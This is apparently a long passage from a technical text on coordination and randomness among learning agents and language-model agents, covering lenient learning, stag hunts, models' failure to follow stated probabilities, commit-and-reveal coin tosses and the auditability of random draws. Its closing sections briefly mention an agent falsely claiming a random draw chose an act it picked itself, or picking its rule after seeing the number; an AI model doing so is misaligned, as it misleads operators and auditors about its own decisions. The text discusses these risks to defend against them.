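An agent can avoid the trap by judging each action by its best possible result instead of its average result. In the climbing game, action 1 can bring at most 11, action 2 at most 7, and action 3 at most 6 for A and 5 for B. If both agents judge actions this way, both choose action 1.

This optimism fails when two pairs of actions are equally good. Claus and Boutilier tested it on a second game, in which both agents get 10 if they both play 1 or both play 3, and 2 if they both play 2. If one plays 1 and the other plays 3, they get −10. Optimistic agents couldn't settle on either good pair. The researchers then had each agent multiply an action's best payoff by its estimate of how likely the partner was to make the matching choice. These agents reached a good pair every time.

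Random payoffs cause another difficulty, because an optimist can mistake one lucky result for a good action. Lenient learning deals with this by starting out optimistic and gradually becoming realistic. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature *T* that starts at 50 and falls by half a percent each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a result that is at least as good as its current estimate. It learns from a worse result only with probability

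1 − e^(−1/(*θT*))

where *θ* sets how lenient the agent is. When *θ* is 1, the agent at first takes account of only 2 percent of disappointing results. After it has used an action 1,000 times, it takes account of 95 percent. By then its partner has mostly stopped choosing at random, so a bad result tells it something about the action itself.

Wei and Luke ran each learning method 10,000 times on the climbing game and on two versions with random payoffs that have the same averages as the original. The table shows how often the agents learned to play the best pair.

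| Method | Fixed payoffs | Some random payoffs | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Learn only from the best result so far | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Learn more slowly from bad results | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient learning | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The researchers tuned every method separately for each game, including the degree of leniency, which they set a million times higher for fixed payoffs than for fully random ones. A designer who doesn't know the game in advance may not do as well. Lenient agents also keep trying an action after it has gone badly many times, so if a payoff of −30 stands for something like a deleted database, they should learn in a simulation.

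Lenient learning still relies on random choices early on, but when the average temperature falls below 2, the agents switch abruptly to always choosing the action with the highest estimate. Wei and Luke found that this switch usually reduced the number of runs in which agents found the best pair and then lost it.

### Exploring together

The agents could also explore jointly, using a shared random draw to decide when to explore and which of the nine pairs of actions to try. If they explore one round in ten, the best pair comes up once in 90 rounds on average, instead of once in 900. They then have to compare the results of whole pairs rather than of their own actions. They could search faster without randomness by trying the nine pairs in a fixed order, which takes nine rounds.

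Trying joint actions in a fixed order soon becomes impractical, because ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses a shared random variable to search such large spaces. At the start of each episode, the program draws one value, which every agent sees and acts on until the episode ends. Each value comes to stand for a different joint plan. Training rewards the agents for making these plans easy to tell apart, since otherwise they might behave the same way whatever the draw. The program also learns which values lead to high payoffs. The agents still need to see the same draw after training, much as agents that rank themselves by random numbers need to see the same numbers.

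Mahajan and colleagues compared this with QMIX, then a leading method for training teams. QMIX estimates a value for each agent's action and assumes that raising any of these values never lowers the value for the team. This makes it easy for agents to act separately, but QMIX can't represent cases where an agent's best action depends on what the others do. In one example, the best pair of actions gave a reward of 10.4 and several others gave 10. After exploring all pairs equally often, QMIX estimated the value of the best pair at 6.08 and one of the others at 11.87. The researchers show that, within a fixed training time, exploring more can make QMIX less likely to learn the best action.

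They also tested both methods on a ten-step game in which the differences between the paths appear only at the end. The median QMIX team got stuck on a path worth 10, while the median team with the shared variable learned the best path, worth 13. Agents that make separate random choices rarely stay on an unfamiliar path together for ten steps, whereas one draw of the shared variable commits them all to it from the start.

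### Language models that stop looking too soon

Language-model agents can explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li et al., 2026), a model delegated each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one of which answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model saw how each had done so far. Over 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the less accurate one.

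The consequences were small in this test. The two agents differ so little that even 25 trials of each would identify the better one only about three times in four, and choosing the wrong one throughout would mean five fewer correct answers on average. But a model that stops after a few rounds has hardly any evidence about which agent is better. In a second test, four different models could consult each other on hard science questions, and GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

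In a third test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant to the question, and had five rounds to consult each other. The relevant passages moved to different copies from question to question, so an agent that kept to this habit and always consulted the same partner would usually miss them. The researchers told the copies to balance exploration with using what they already knew, and showed them their full record, but the copies still did worse than agents that picked a partner at random.

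The remedy that worked best in these tests, called MACE, makes no random choices. For each possible partner, MACE estimates how useful a consultation would be, from features such as how much the partner's answer differs from the agent's own. It then adds a bonus that is larger when the agent has little experience with that kind of consultation, and picks the partner with the highest total. MACE improved results on all three benchmarks, including for GPT-5. With its learned settings frozen, it also beat the other methods on a fourth benchmark it had not trained on.

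Choosing a partner at random is therefore a useful baseline, but a rule that makes the agent explore what it knows least about can do better. Such a rule is safe here because the copies hold different passages and histories, whereas identical agents with identical observations would all choose the same partner. The models in these tests are no longer current, so a designer should check whether a newer model has the same habit before adding a rule to correct it.

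### Noise does not aim at the better outcome

Suppose 20 agents meet in random pairs and play a stag hunt. Each agent chooses either stag, a joint project that needs both agents, or hare, a safe project it can do alone. If both choose stag, each gets 4. An agent that chooses stag alone gets 0, and one that chooses hare always gets 3. Everyone choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing hare, but every agent gets less when all choose hare.

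Choosing stag is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 3/4 likely to choose it too. Suppose each of 20 agents makes its best reply to what the others did in the last round, but occasionally deviates at random. If everyone is choosing hare, about 15 agents must deviate in the same round to make the rest switch to stag, because an agent switches only after at least 15 of the other 19 have chosen stag. If everyone is choosing stag, about five deviations are enough to make the rest switch to hare.

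| Chance that each agent deviates | Average wait for 5 deviations at once | Average wait for 15 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 rounds | 105 billion rounds |
| 1% | 730,000 rounds | 7 × 10²⁵ rounds |

Rare noise therefore moves the group from the better equilibrium to the worse one, hare, and practically never back. Making the noise rarer lengthens the time the group takes to leave either equilibrium, but the increase is far greater for hare.

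Two papers published in 1993 established this in general: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions*, by Peyton Young. Their agents learn somewhat differently, with Young's responding to a sample of recent play. Both papers identify the stochastically stable outcomes, where the group still spends a substantial share of its time as the noise shrinks toward zero. In two-action coordination games with equal roles, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action has the higher average payoff when the other agent is equally likely to take either action. Here, hare is risk-dominant because it yields 3 against such a partner, while stag averages 2.

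In the earlier example of two file formats, occasional random trials worked because the better format, Y, also had the higher average payoff against a partner equally likely to use either format (1, versus 0.5 for X). A designer who wants to rely on noise should do this calculation first.

If the better outcome isn't risk-dominant, the designer can change the payoffs until it is. In the stag hunt, guaranteeing more than 2 to an agent that chooses stag alone would be enough. An announced switch is even faster. If 16 of the 20 agents choose stag on the same day, each of them does better than it would with hare, and the other four gain by joining.

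### Entropy bonuses and sudden shifts

Some learning methods give agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, multiplied by a temperature *T*. An agent that maximizes its payoff plus this bonus chooses better actions more often, but never always. If two such agents play the stag hunt and each chooses stag with probability *x*, their choices are in balance when

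*x*/(1 − *x*) = e^((4*x* − 3)/*T*)

The expression 4*x* − 3 is how much more stag pays than hare.

At a temperature of 0.2, this equation has two stable solutions. In one, both agents choose stag 99 percent of the time, and in the other they almost never do. As the temperature rises, the first solution changes slowly until it disappears at about 0.28. Raising the temperature from 0.27 to 0.29 reduces how often agents choose stag from 95 percent of the time to about 1 time in 30,000. Lowering it again doesn't bring stag back, because choosing hare is also stable at low temperatures. Agents also end up choosing hare if they start at a high temperature and slowly cool down, as they do in many training programs.

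Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that a tiny change in the exploration setting can abruptly change the number and stability of the equilibria. This can raise or lower the group's payoff, with no general limit on the harm. In the file-format example, raising the temperature above about 0.32 moves both agents from format X to the better format Y, and they keep using Y after the temperature falls again. A temporary burst of exploration can therefore do lasting good or harm, so designers should test it in small steps on a copy of the system.

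*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an entropy term to make a team of language models settle on one way of working. The paper argues that such teams are unstable because several conventions are each self-consistent and nothing leads the agents to choose the same one. For example, one agent may try to divide up the work while another expects the team to debate it. Under certain conditions, a strong enough entropy term leaves the team's game with only one equilibrium, so learning has a single target.

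The researchers built one version that only learns how to adjust the language models' prompts and another that also fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the two versions beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively.

A single equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the stag hunt, the entropy bonus also leaves only one equilibrium once the temperature passes 0.28, where the agents nearly always choose hare. The method makes most sense when the possible conventions are about equally good and most of the harm comes from mixing them.

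### Learning investors that flee a sound fund

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger coordination problem. Thirty investors in a fund each decide whether to take out 1 now or stay. If all of them stay, each later gets 2*θ*, where *θ* measures how sound the fund is. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay. When *θ* is between 0.5 and 0.77, everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, but everyone is better off if all stay.

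Q-learning investors consistently withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. At that threshold, an investor expects the same payoff from staying as from withdrawing if each of the others is equally likely to do either. The investors therefore followed the risk-dominant equilibrium, which was the better one over most of the range. At a *θ* of 0.55, however, they all withdrew and received 1 each, when they could have received 1.10 each if they had all stayed.

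The investors did much worse when the researchers made the fund's payments risky. The fund now paid in full with probability *θ* and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed, so the average payoffs were unchanged. Yet the investors withdrew even at values of *θ* up to about 0.85, where staying is better on average whatever the others do.

Each default lowered an investor's estimate of the value of staying by 10 percent. When *θ* is 0.8, investors earn an average of 1.6 each if everyone stays, and five defaults in a row are enough to push an estimate of 1.6 below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The investor then withdraws and learns more about staying only when it explores. Exploration faded during training, so the investor had fewer and fewer chances to correct the mistake.

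Anand and colleagues argue that exploring at a constant rate would produce more accurate estimates, but they consider it too costly to be realistic and did not test it. The correction might also be weak. At a *θ* of 0.8, an investor that stays while the other 29 withdraw averages 1.05, barely more than the 1 it gets by withdrawing.

A non-random change did help. When the fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, and less otherwise to keep the average the same, investors no longer withdrew when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Slower learning only delayed the withdrawals. Investors run by the language model DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from average payoffs, so the risk of default hardly affected them. But when both equilibria were possible, copies given the same prompt formed different beliefs about the other investors, and some stayed while others left.

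### Where noise has helped

Some helpful noise comes from learning itself. An agent that updates its estimates after only a few rounds is more affected by luck than one that averages over many. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn studied two Q-learning-style agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each remembering only the last round. The noise from learning on few rounds doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80 percent, but only when the agents cared strongly about future payoffs, learned slowly and rarely explored. The result therefore supports noisy estimates rather than frequent random actions. They also warn that high cooperation can take a very long time to develop.

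Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found a similar effect in a stag hunt. Their agents learned from batches of rounds, and the fluctuations in their learning shrink with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 25 is twice as noisy as a batch of 100. Agents that started out defecting began to cooperate sooner with smaller batches. The same fluctuations can also end cooperation. When exploration is rare, the agents spend more of their time cooperating if cooperation is risk-dominant. It is not risk-dominant with the payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 used above.

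Their work also shows that more exploration can destroy cooperation. In a one-round game where helping costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, agents that start with optimistic estimates can keep cooperating because they explore too little, even though defecting has a higher payoff. This cooperation ends when the exploration rate exceeds 1 − √(*c*/*b*), which is 50 percent if the benefit is four times the cost.

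The kind of noise matters too. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which random noise in the payoffs increased cooperation among learners if the noise included occasional very large jumps, but not if it followed an ordinary bell curve.

The clearest evidence for adding noise on purpose comes from an experiment with people, reported in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017). Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis gave groups of 20 a coloring task. Each member chose a color and could see only the neighbors' choices, and the group succeeded when no two neighbors had the same color. In some groups, three members were bots. The bots chose at random 0, 10 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the group, and otherwise chose the color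 that clashed with the fewest neighbors. The researchers placed them in central positions with many neighbors, at the edges of the network, or in random positions.

Central bots that acted randomly 10 percent of the time cut the median solution time by 55.6 percent, from 232 seconds to 103. The other combinations of position and randomness didn't clearly help. Bots with no randomness could leave a group stuck in an arrangement where no single change would remove the last clash. Bots that acted randomly 30 percent of the time created too many new clashes, and bots at the edges or in random positions had too little influence even at 10 percent randomness. Part of the benefit came from changes in how people responded to one another, including people who weren't the bots' neighbors.

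The coloring task is also unusually well suited to noise. Every valid coloring is equally good, so the noise only has to dislodge a stuck group, without steering it toward a particular coloring. A failed attempt wastes a few seconds, and the task ends as soon as the group succeeds, so the bots can't undo the solution afterward.

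## Drawing the random choice

The bots in Shirado and Christakis's coloring task made their random moves with ordinary computer code. A language-model agent must decide that randomizing makes sense, choose the probabilities, and make a draw that follows them. It can fail at any one of these steps while doing the other two well, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### Where models fail in a simple game

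*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a game called asymmetric matching pennies, in which Row does better if the two players' choices match and Column does better if they differ. The table gives the prizes in dollars for one version of the game, with Row's prize listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

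If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column earns 20 − 10*p* from Left and 10 + 10*p* from Right. These are equal when *p* is 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns 10 + 70*q* from Top and 20 − 10*q* from Bottom, which are equal when *q* is 1/8. So in equilibrium, the size of Row's large prize affects only how often Column plays Left, and Row plays Top half the time whether that prize is 20, 40 or 80.

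Foster tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they reasoned before answering, each model played Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 percent of its replies at the highest prize. People in an earlier experiment did so 96 percent of the time. A Column player that knows this can always play Right and earn nearly 20, instead of the 15 it would get in equilibrium.

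At the lowest prize, the models played Top about half the time, but they weren't randomizing. Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts, and Gemma 4, playing as Row, chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies.

Many replies contained the right probabilities. Foster read a sample of 68, including 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. In all 28, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma 4 wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This isn't clearly a mistake in a single game, because both actions earn the same against an opponent that plays the equilibrium, and the prompt didn't ask the models to randomize. But opponents can exploit a model's habits if they can learn them, which they can do by playing against any other copy of it.

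The setting also affects whether models think of randomizing. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found that models could derive the right mix for a matching-pennies game. They were much less likely to consider mixing in a similar game about a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product while a rival tried to match its choice. In that game, they tried to outguess the rival instead.

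*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), by a different researcher named Yang, tested the decision to randomize on its own by making the random draw for the models. Each player had seven horses of different speeds and raced one unused horse per round against one of the opponent's. In every round, the program offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. If the opponent picks at random, each horse is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's horses, so every order has the same expected score, and random play by both sides is an equilibrium.

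The two weaker models mostly ignored the offer. The three stronger ones, which included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, accepted it mainly when the prompt identified random play as the equilibrium. They also stopped randomizing against weaker opponents, which makes sense because random play can't exploit an opponent's habits. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, and all five models are now old.

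### Odds that turn into certainties

In a second task, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. The task had no opponent and no strategy to work out. When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, four of the six always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840.

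Yang and Zhang found the same abrupt switch at 50 percent in all eight models they tested on a similar task. When asked to answer "1" with probability 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. It chose "sun" far more often than "moon" when told to give them equal odds, but never chose "sun" when its stated probability fell to 49 percent.

If a model treated the policies from earlier sections in this way, none of them would work.

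| Policy | Stated probability | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies edit one file | Go 2/7 of the time | Both always wait |
| Sixteen copies claim one job | Claim 1/16 of the time | Nobody ever claims it |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Forgive just under 1/3 of defections | It never forgives |
| Threat to close an account | Close after 3% of offences | It never closes the account |
| Response to an offer of 4 out of 10 | Accept 83% of the time | It always accepts |

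Showing a model its past choices produces a different error, which is switching too often. Foster had the models make ten decisions in a row with a record of their earlier choices. When the two letters were supposed to be equally likely, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which happens in only about a quarter of sequences of ten fair coin tosses.

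Such regularity can be as easy to exploit as a fixed choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran 50 rounds of matching pennies and found that the larger models also used both actions equally often by alternating between them. In some runs, one player won every round even though both players used each action half the time.

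### Why temperature is no substitute

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the scores of two answers differ by *g*, the model picks the higher-scoring one with odds of e^(*g*/*T*) to 1.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured these gaps in GPT-4o and found that some were larger than 14. A 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a *T* of 14/ln(7/3), or about 16.5. The highest available setting is 2, at which the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 replies.

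A higher temperature limit wouldn't solve the problem, because the gap doesn't reflect the intended odds. A temperature that happened to produce 70/30 for one prompt would give the wrong split for another. Temperature also affects every other word the model writes. In Foster's task, Gemma 4 gave a valid answer only 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 2. At the lower temperatures Foster kept, it chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 immediate answers with unequal odds.

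When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, its average error fell from 17.6 percentage points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at a temperature of 1, but no further at 1.25. With reasoning, its error at a temperature of 1 was 18.4 points. Sampling can vary the wording of the reasoning, but if nearly every version reaches the same conclusion, the answer is settled before the model writes the final letter.

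Training may be part of the cause. In the three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, versions trained to follow instructions deviated further from stated probabilities than their base models did. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls.

The prompt's language can also affect how much a model's choices vary. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 varied its choices widely when asked in English for a random number from −10 to 10, but not at all when asked in Chinese.

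### Better draws inside the model

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell a model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. This can remove a lot of bias. Suppose each character has an odd code 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of ten such codes is odd is then within 0.01 percentage points of 50 percent.

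With this method, DeepSeek-R1 followed stated probabilities almost as closely as a real random number generator. It also broke about even in rock-paper-scissors against ten bots designed to exploit patterns. GPT-4o also improved considerably. But Jang and colleagues found that leading GPT-4o through a sampling procedure hardly helped, because its initial random number was already biased. The difference is probably due to the long string, whose many characters let the arithmetic average out the bias.

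*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeat patterns in their strings, which makes the resulting choices biased and correlated. Misaki and Akiba also found that small models may get the calculation wrong, and that models using only the first character stay biased.

Training can reduce the error directly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) rewarded a small model for outcomes that were too rare in its recent answers and penalized it for those that were too common. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8 to 4.1 percent. That is still about eight times the stated probability, which would be unacceptable if heads meant closing a customer's account.

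### A random number generator outside the model

An external randomizer avoids these problems. In another version of both tasks, Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1 and decide how to use it. The second and third columns show the average gap between stated and actual frequencies. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points for Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and 1.3 for the others, which made more choices.

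| Model | Gap without randomizer | Gap with randomizer | Requested a number, highest prize | Played Top as Row, highest prize | Opponent's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 55% | none detected |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 58% | none detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% | 78% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 56% | 74% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 99% | 11% |
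| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 93% | 53% | 14% |

The last three columns come from the matching-pennies game with the randomizer available. The final column shows how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game.

All six models could carry out stated probabilities with the randomizer, so their earlier failure in that task came from making the random draw themselves. In the game, they failed for different reasons. Gemma 4 rarely used the randomizer when the prize was high. Nemotron usually used it but chose the wrong probabilities. As Column at the highest prize, it played Left 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent, and an opponent that always played Top would have earned 68 percent more than in equilibrium. Haiku came close to equilibrium once it had the randomizer.

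An operator who knows the right probabilities should therefore specify them and make the draw compulsory. If the model chooses the probabilities, it should commit to them, and to which numbers lead to which action, before it sees the random number. For example, a model simulating a fair coin can assign heads to numbers below 1/2 or to numbers of at least 1/2. Either rule is fair if the model picks it in advance, but a model that picks the rule after seeing the number can choose the result. Foster's results show no sign that models did this, but having a program apply a fixed rule prevents it.

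### Copies that draw the same number

Misaki and Akiba treat a model's output as a function of its prompt, its temperature and a random seed, so copies that share all three give the same answer. If the two copies in the file game share a seed and each goes with probability 2/7, both go 29 percent of the time and both wait otherwise. Each loses 1.14 on average, whereas with independent draws each would gain 0.29.

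A cache can cause the same failure. Some systems store the reply to a prompt and return it whenever the same prompt arrives, so a second copy receives the first copy's draw. The draw should happen in code that runs after any cached reply is returned. Foster's program derived each seed from a master seed, the decision's identifier and the number of the draw. A team of copies should also include each copy's identifier in the seed.

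Separate seeds don't help if the model isn't randomizing. Foster compared independent replies from the same model to the same prompt. At the highest prize, two replies from a model playing Row matched 90 to 99 percent of the time without the randomizer, depending on the model. With the randomizer, Haiku, Luna and Nemotron matched about half the time, as fair draws would, but Gemma 4 still matched 98 percent of the time.

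### A toss that neither side can rig

When two companies' agents toss a coin to settle a dispute over a machine slot, neither has a reason to trust the other's toss. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people can toss a coin by telephone. Modern versions of his commit-and-reveal method often use a hash function, which turns any message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the message, or find two messages with the same code.

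1. Agent A secretly picks 0 or 1 at random, adds a long random string, and sends B the hash of the two together.
2. Agent B picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it openly.
3. A reveals its number and its string.
4. B hashes them and checks that the code matches the one it received.
5. If the two numbers are equal, A gets the slot. Otherwise B does.

A can't change its number after seeing B's, because the hash would no longer match. The random string keeps B from working out A's number by hashing 0 and 1 and seeing which result matches. The result is fair as long as at least one of them picks at random.

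The weakness is that A learns the result first and, if it has lost, can go silent and blame the network. If the agents then start again, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent, and a second excuse raises it to 87.5 percent. The simplest remedy is to count a missing reveal as a loss, although A would then also lose the slot after a real network failure. Adding rounds of messages may shrink the bias a quitter can cause, but Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that it can't remove the bias completely if the honest party must still end up with a fair coin when the other quits.

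When the draw decides whether a threat is carried out, it matters who commits first. Suppose a supplier and a customer want a 3 percent chance that the supplier closes the account. Each picks a number from 0 to 99, they add the two, and the supplier closes the account if the last two digits are 00, 01 or 02. The customer should commit first, and the supplier should also close the account if the customer doesn't reveal its number. If the supplier committed first, it could withhold its number whenever the result required it to close the account and it would rather not.

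### Public beacons and private proofs

A public randomness beacon avoids the problem of quitting, because neither agent makes the draw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a new signed random number every minute. Two agents can agree that A wins if the first number published after noon is even, and B wins if it is odd. They must agree before the number appears, or one of them could propose a minute whose number it already knows is favorable.

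The agents also have to trust the beacon's operator not to choose the number or leak it early. Drand, a beacon run jointly by several organizations, reduces this risk by requiring a set number of them to cooperate to produce each value.

A team can also use a beacon to rank its members without exchanging messages. Each agent hashes the beacon's number with each member's name in turn and sorts the results, so all the agents get the same order. But a beacon doesn't work for choices that must stay hidden, because a rival that knows the rule can work out the choice as soon as the number appears.

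A verifiable random function suits hidden choices that others need to check later. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced the idea in 1999. An agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. With the secret key, the agent can turn any input, such as a partner's name and a round number, into exactly one output, which looks random to everyone else. The agent can also produce a proof that the output is correct, and anyone with the public key can check that proof.

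An agent that forgives 30 percent of defections could forgive when the output falls in the lowest 30 percent of its range. The partner can't predict which defections will be forgiven, so it can't time them to exploit the agent, but it can check each decision afterward. The agent can't redraw until it gets a result it likes, but it could generate many keys and publish one that gives convenient results for inputs it can foresee. Adding a beacon number released after the key is published to each input prevents this.

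### When agents see slightly different things

A shared random number can also help agents with the same goal when their information differs slightly. In *Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, two players each choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, *u* (a value between 0 and 2) if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Each sees its own reading of *u*, with a small independent error of up to *ε*, and they can't talk afterwards.

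Under the obvious rule, which is to choose Y when the reading is above 1, the players mismatch half the time if *u* is exactly 1, because each reading is equally likely to fall on either side. Private randomness can't fix this. A player's chance of choosing Y changes smoothly as *u* rises, so if it starts below one half and ends above it, it must equal one half at some value of *u*. At that value, the players match only half the time, whatever the other player does. A player whose chance never crosses one half does badly at one end of the range instead.

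The solution is for the players to use one shared random draw to pick a threshold between 1 − √*ε* and 1 + √*ε*. Each player chooses Y if its reading is above the threshold. Their choices differ only if the threshold falls between their two readings, which happens with probability at most √*ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, this probability is at most 10 percent for any value of *u*, and about 3 percent when *u* is exactly 1.

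One commenter objected that the players could fix the threshold in advance, since randomness helps only against an adversary who picks *u* to cause trouble. Even according to the post, players who know how likely each value of *u* is don't need a random draw. If *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a fixed threshold of 1 and the random threshold both produce a mismatch in about 1 round in 300.

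But a lasting near-tie can do the same damage as an adversary. If X and Y are two servers of equal speed, agents with a fixed threshold at that speed will choose different servers in half of all rounds while the tie lasts. Agents that can exchange messages don't need randomness, because one can choose a server and tell the other. A shared random draw is useful when both agents can read a beacon but can't reach each other in time.

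## Predictability and accountability

Even a properly made random draw can leave the people around an agent worse off than a fixed rule would. Operators can't predict the individual act, testers can't easily reproduce a failure, and anyone harmed gets no reason specific to them. An agent can also choose an act and then falsely claim that the draw selected it. The usual reply, which holds for only some decisions, is that a declared distribution (the probabilities an operator states in advance) is predictable even when the individual act isn't.

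### Foreseeing the act

Suppose a supplier's agent has a 3 percent chance of closing a customer's account after each offence. Whoever approves this policy approves every closure it will produce, without knowing when any will happen. A sales manager can't warn the customer that a closure is coming, and a colleague who would have spotted a mistake has no time to step in. A fixed rule, such as closing the account after the tenth offence, gives the manager and the colleague notice.

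The declared rate does allow planning over many offences. In 1,000 offences, the supplier should expect 30 closures, and the total will fall between 20 and 40 about 95 percent of the time. Stating the odds can even make an agent more predictable. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers to the same crisis question, without any stated odds for that variation.

The reply fails for acts that are rare and can't be undone. A supplier with thousands of customers can plan around a 3 percent rate, but each customer has only one account to lose. The operator's risk also grows with the number of agents. If exploring unfamiliar commands gives an agent a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of deleting a database, a single agent will probably run for more than a year without deleting one. With 1,000 such agents, the operator has a 63 percent chance each day of losing at least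 one database. For acts like these, the operator has to decide whether the outcome itself would be acceptable, however low the odds.

Some of the unpredictability is avoidable, because an agent usually needs to keep only its opponent guessing. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on checking automated decisions, gives the example of tax audits. Random selection keeps tax cheats from knowing whether to prepare for an audit, but the tax office can read the list as soon as its program has drawn it. An agent could likewise draw its random choices a day ahead and show them to its operator, as long as the list doesn't leak.

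### Repeating a failure

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. After a repair, they need another 3,000 clean runs to be reasonably sure the failure is gone. If the failure occurs only when two agents each make an unlucky 1-in-1,000 draw at the same time, both figures rise to about three million.

Recording the seed solves much of the accountability problem. Kroll and colleagues recommend that a program compute all its random numbers from one recorded seed, so that anyone who has the seed can replay its choices. They contrast this with the software for the US diversity visa lottery, which took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the lottery and get the same winners, even with the code.

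Later work extends replay to language models. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on its own service, describes a system that fixes the seed and records it in a receipt. On two machines with the same type of chip, all 10,000 runs matched exactly. A different type of chip produced slightly different internal scores, so an auditor needs matching hardware. *DiFR* (2025) tolerates small differences by comparing a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same seed. Within 300 tokens (short pieces of text), it detected almost perfectly whether a provider was running a heavily compressed version of the model.

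If the system logs the model's judgment of the situation, an auditor can check a draw by taking that judgment as given and rerunning only the few lines of code that made the draw. The auditor then doesn't have to recreate the whole interaction, which replaying the model can't do if a website has changed or another company's agent was involved.

### A reason for the person who loses

An agent that uses randomness to decide whether to close an account can treat two customers with the same record differently. The one who loses her account learns only that a random number fell below 0.03. Under a fixed rule, she could at least argue that she hadn't broken it.

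The operator can reply that the policy had a purpose and that everyone with her record faced the same odds. This is a good answer when somebody had to lose. If two people have equal claims to one place, a fair toss gives each of them the same chance of getting it. The answer is weaker for the customer, because the supplier could have kept both accounts open.

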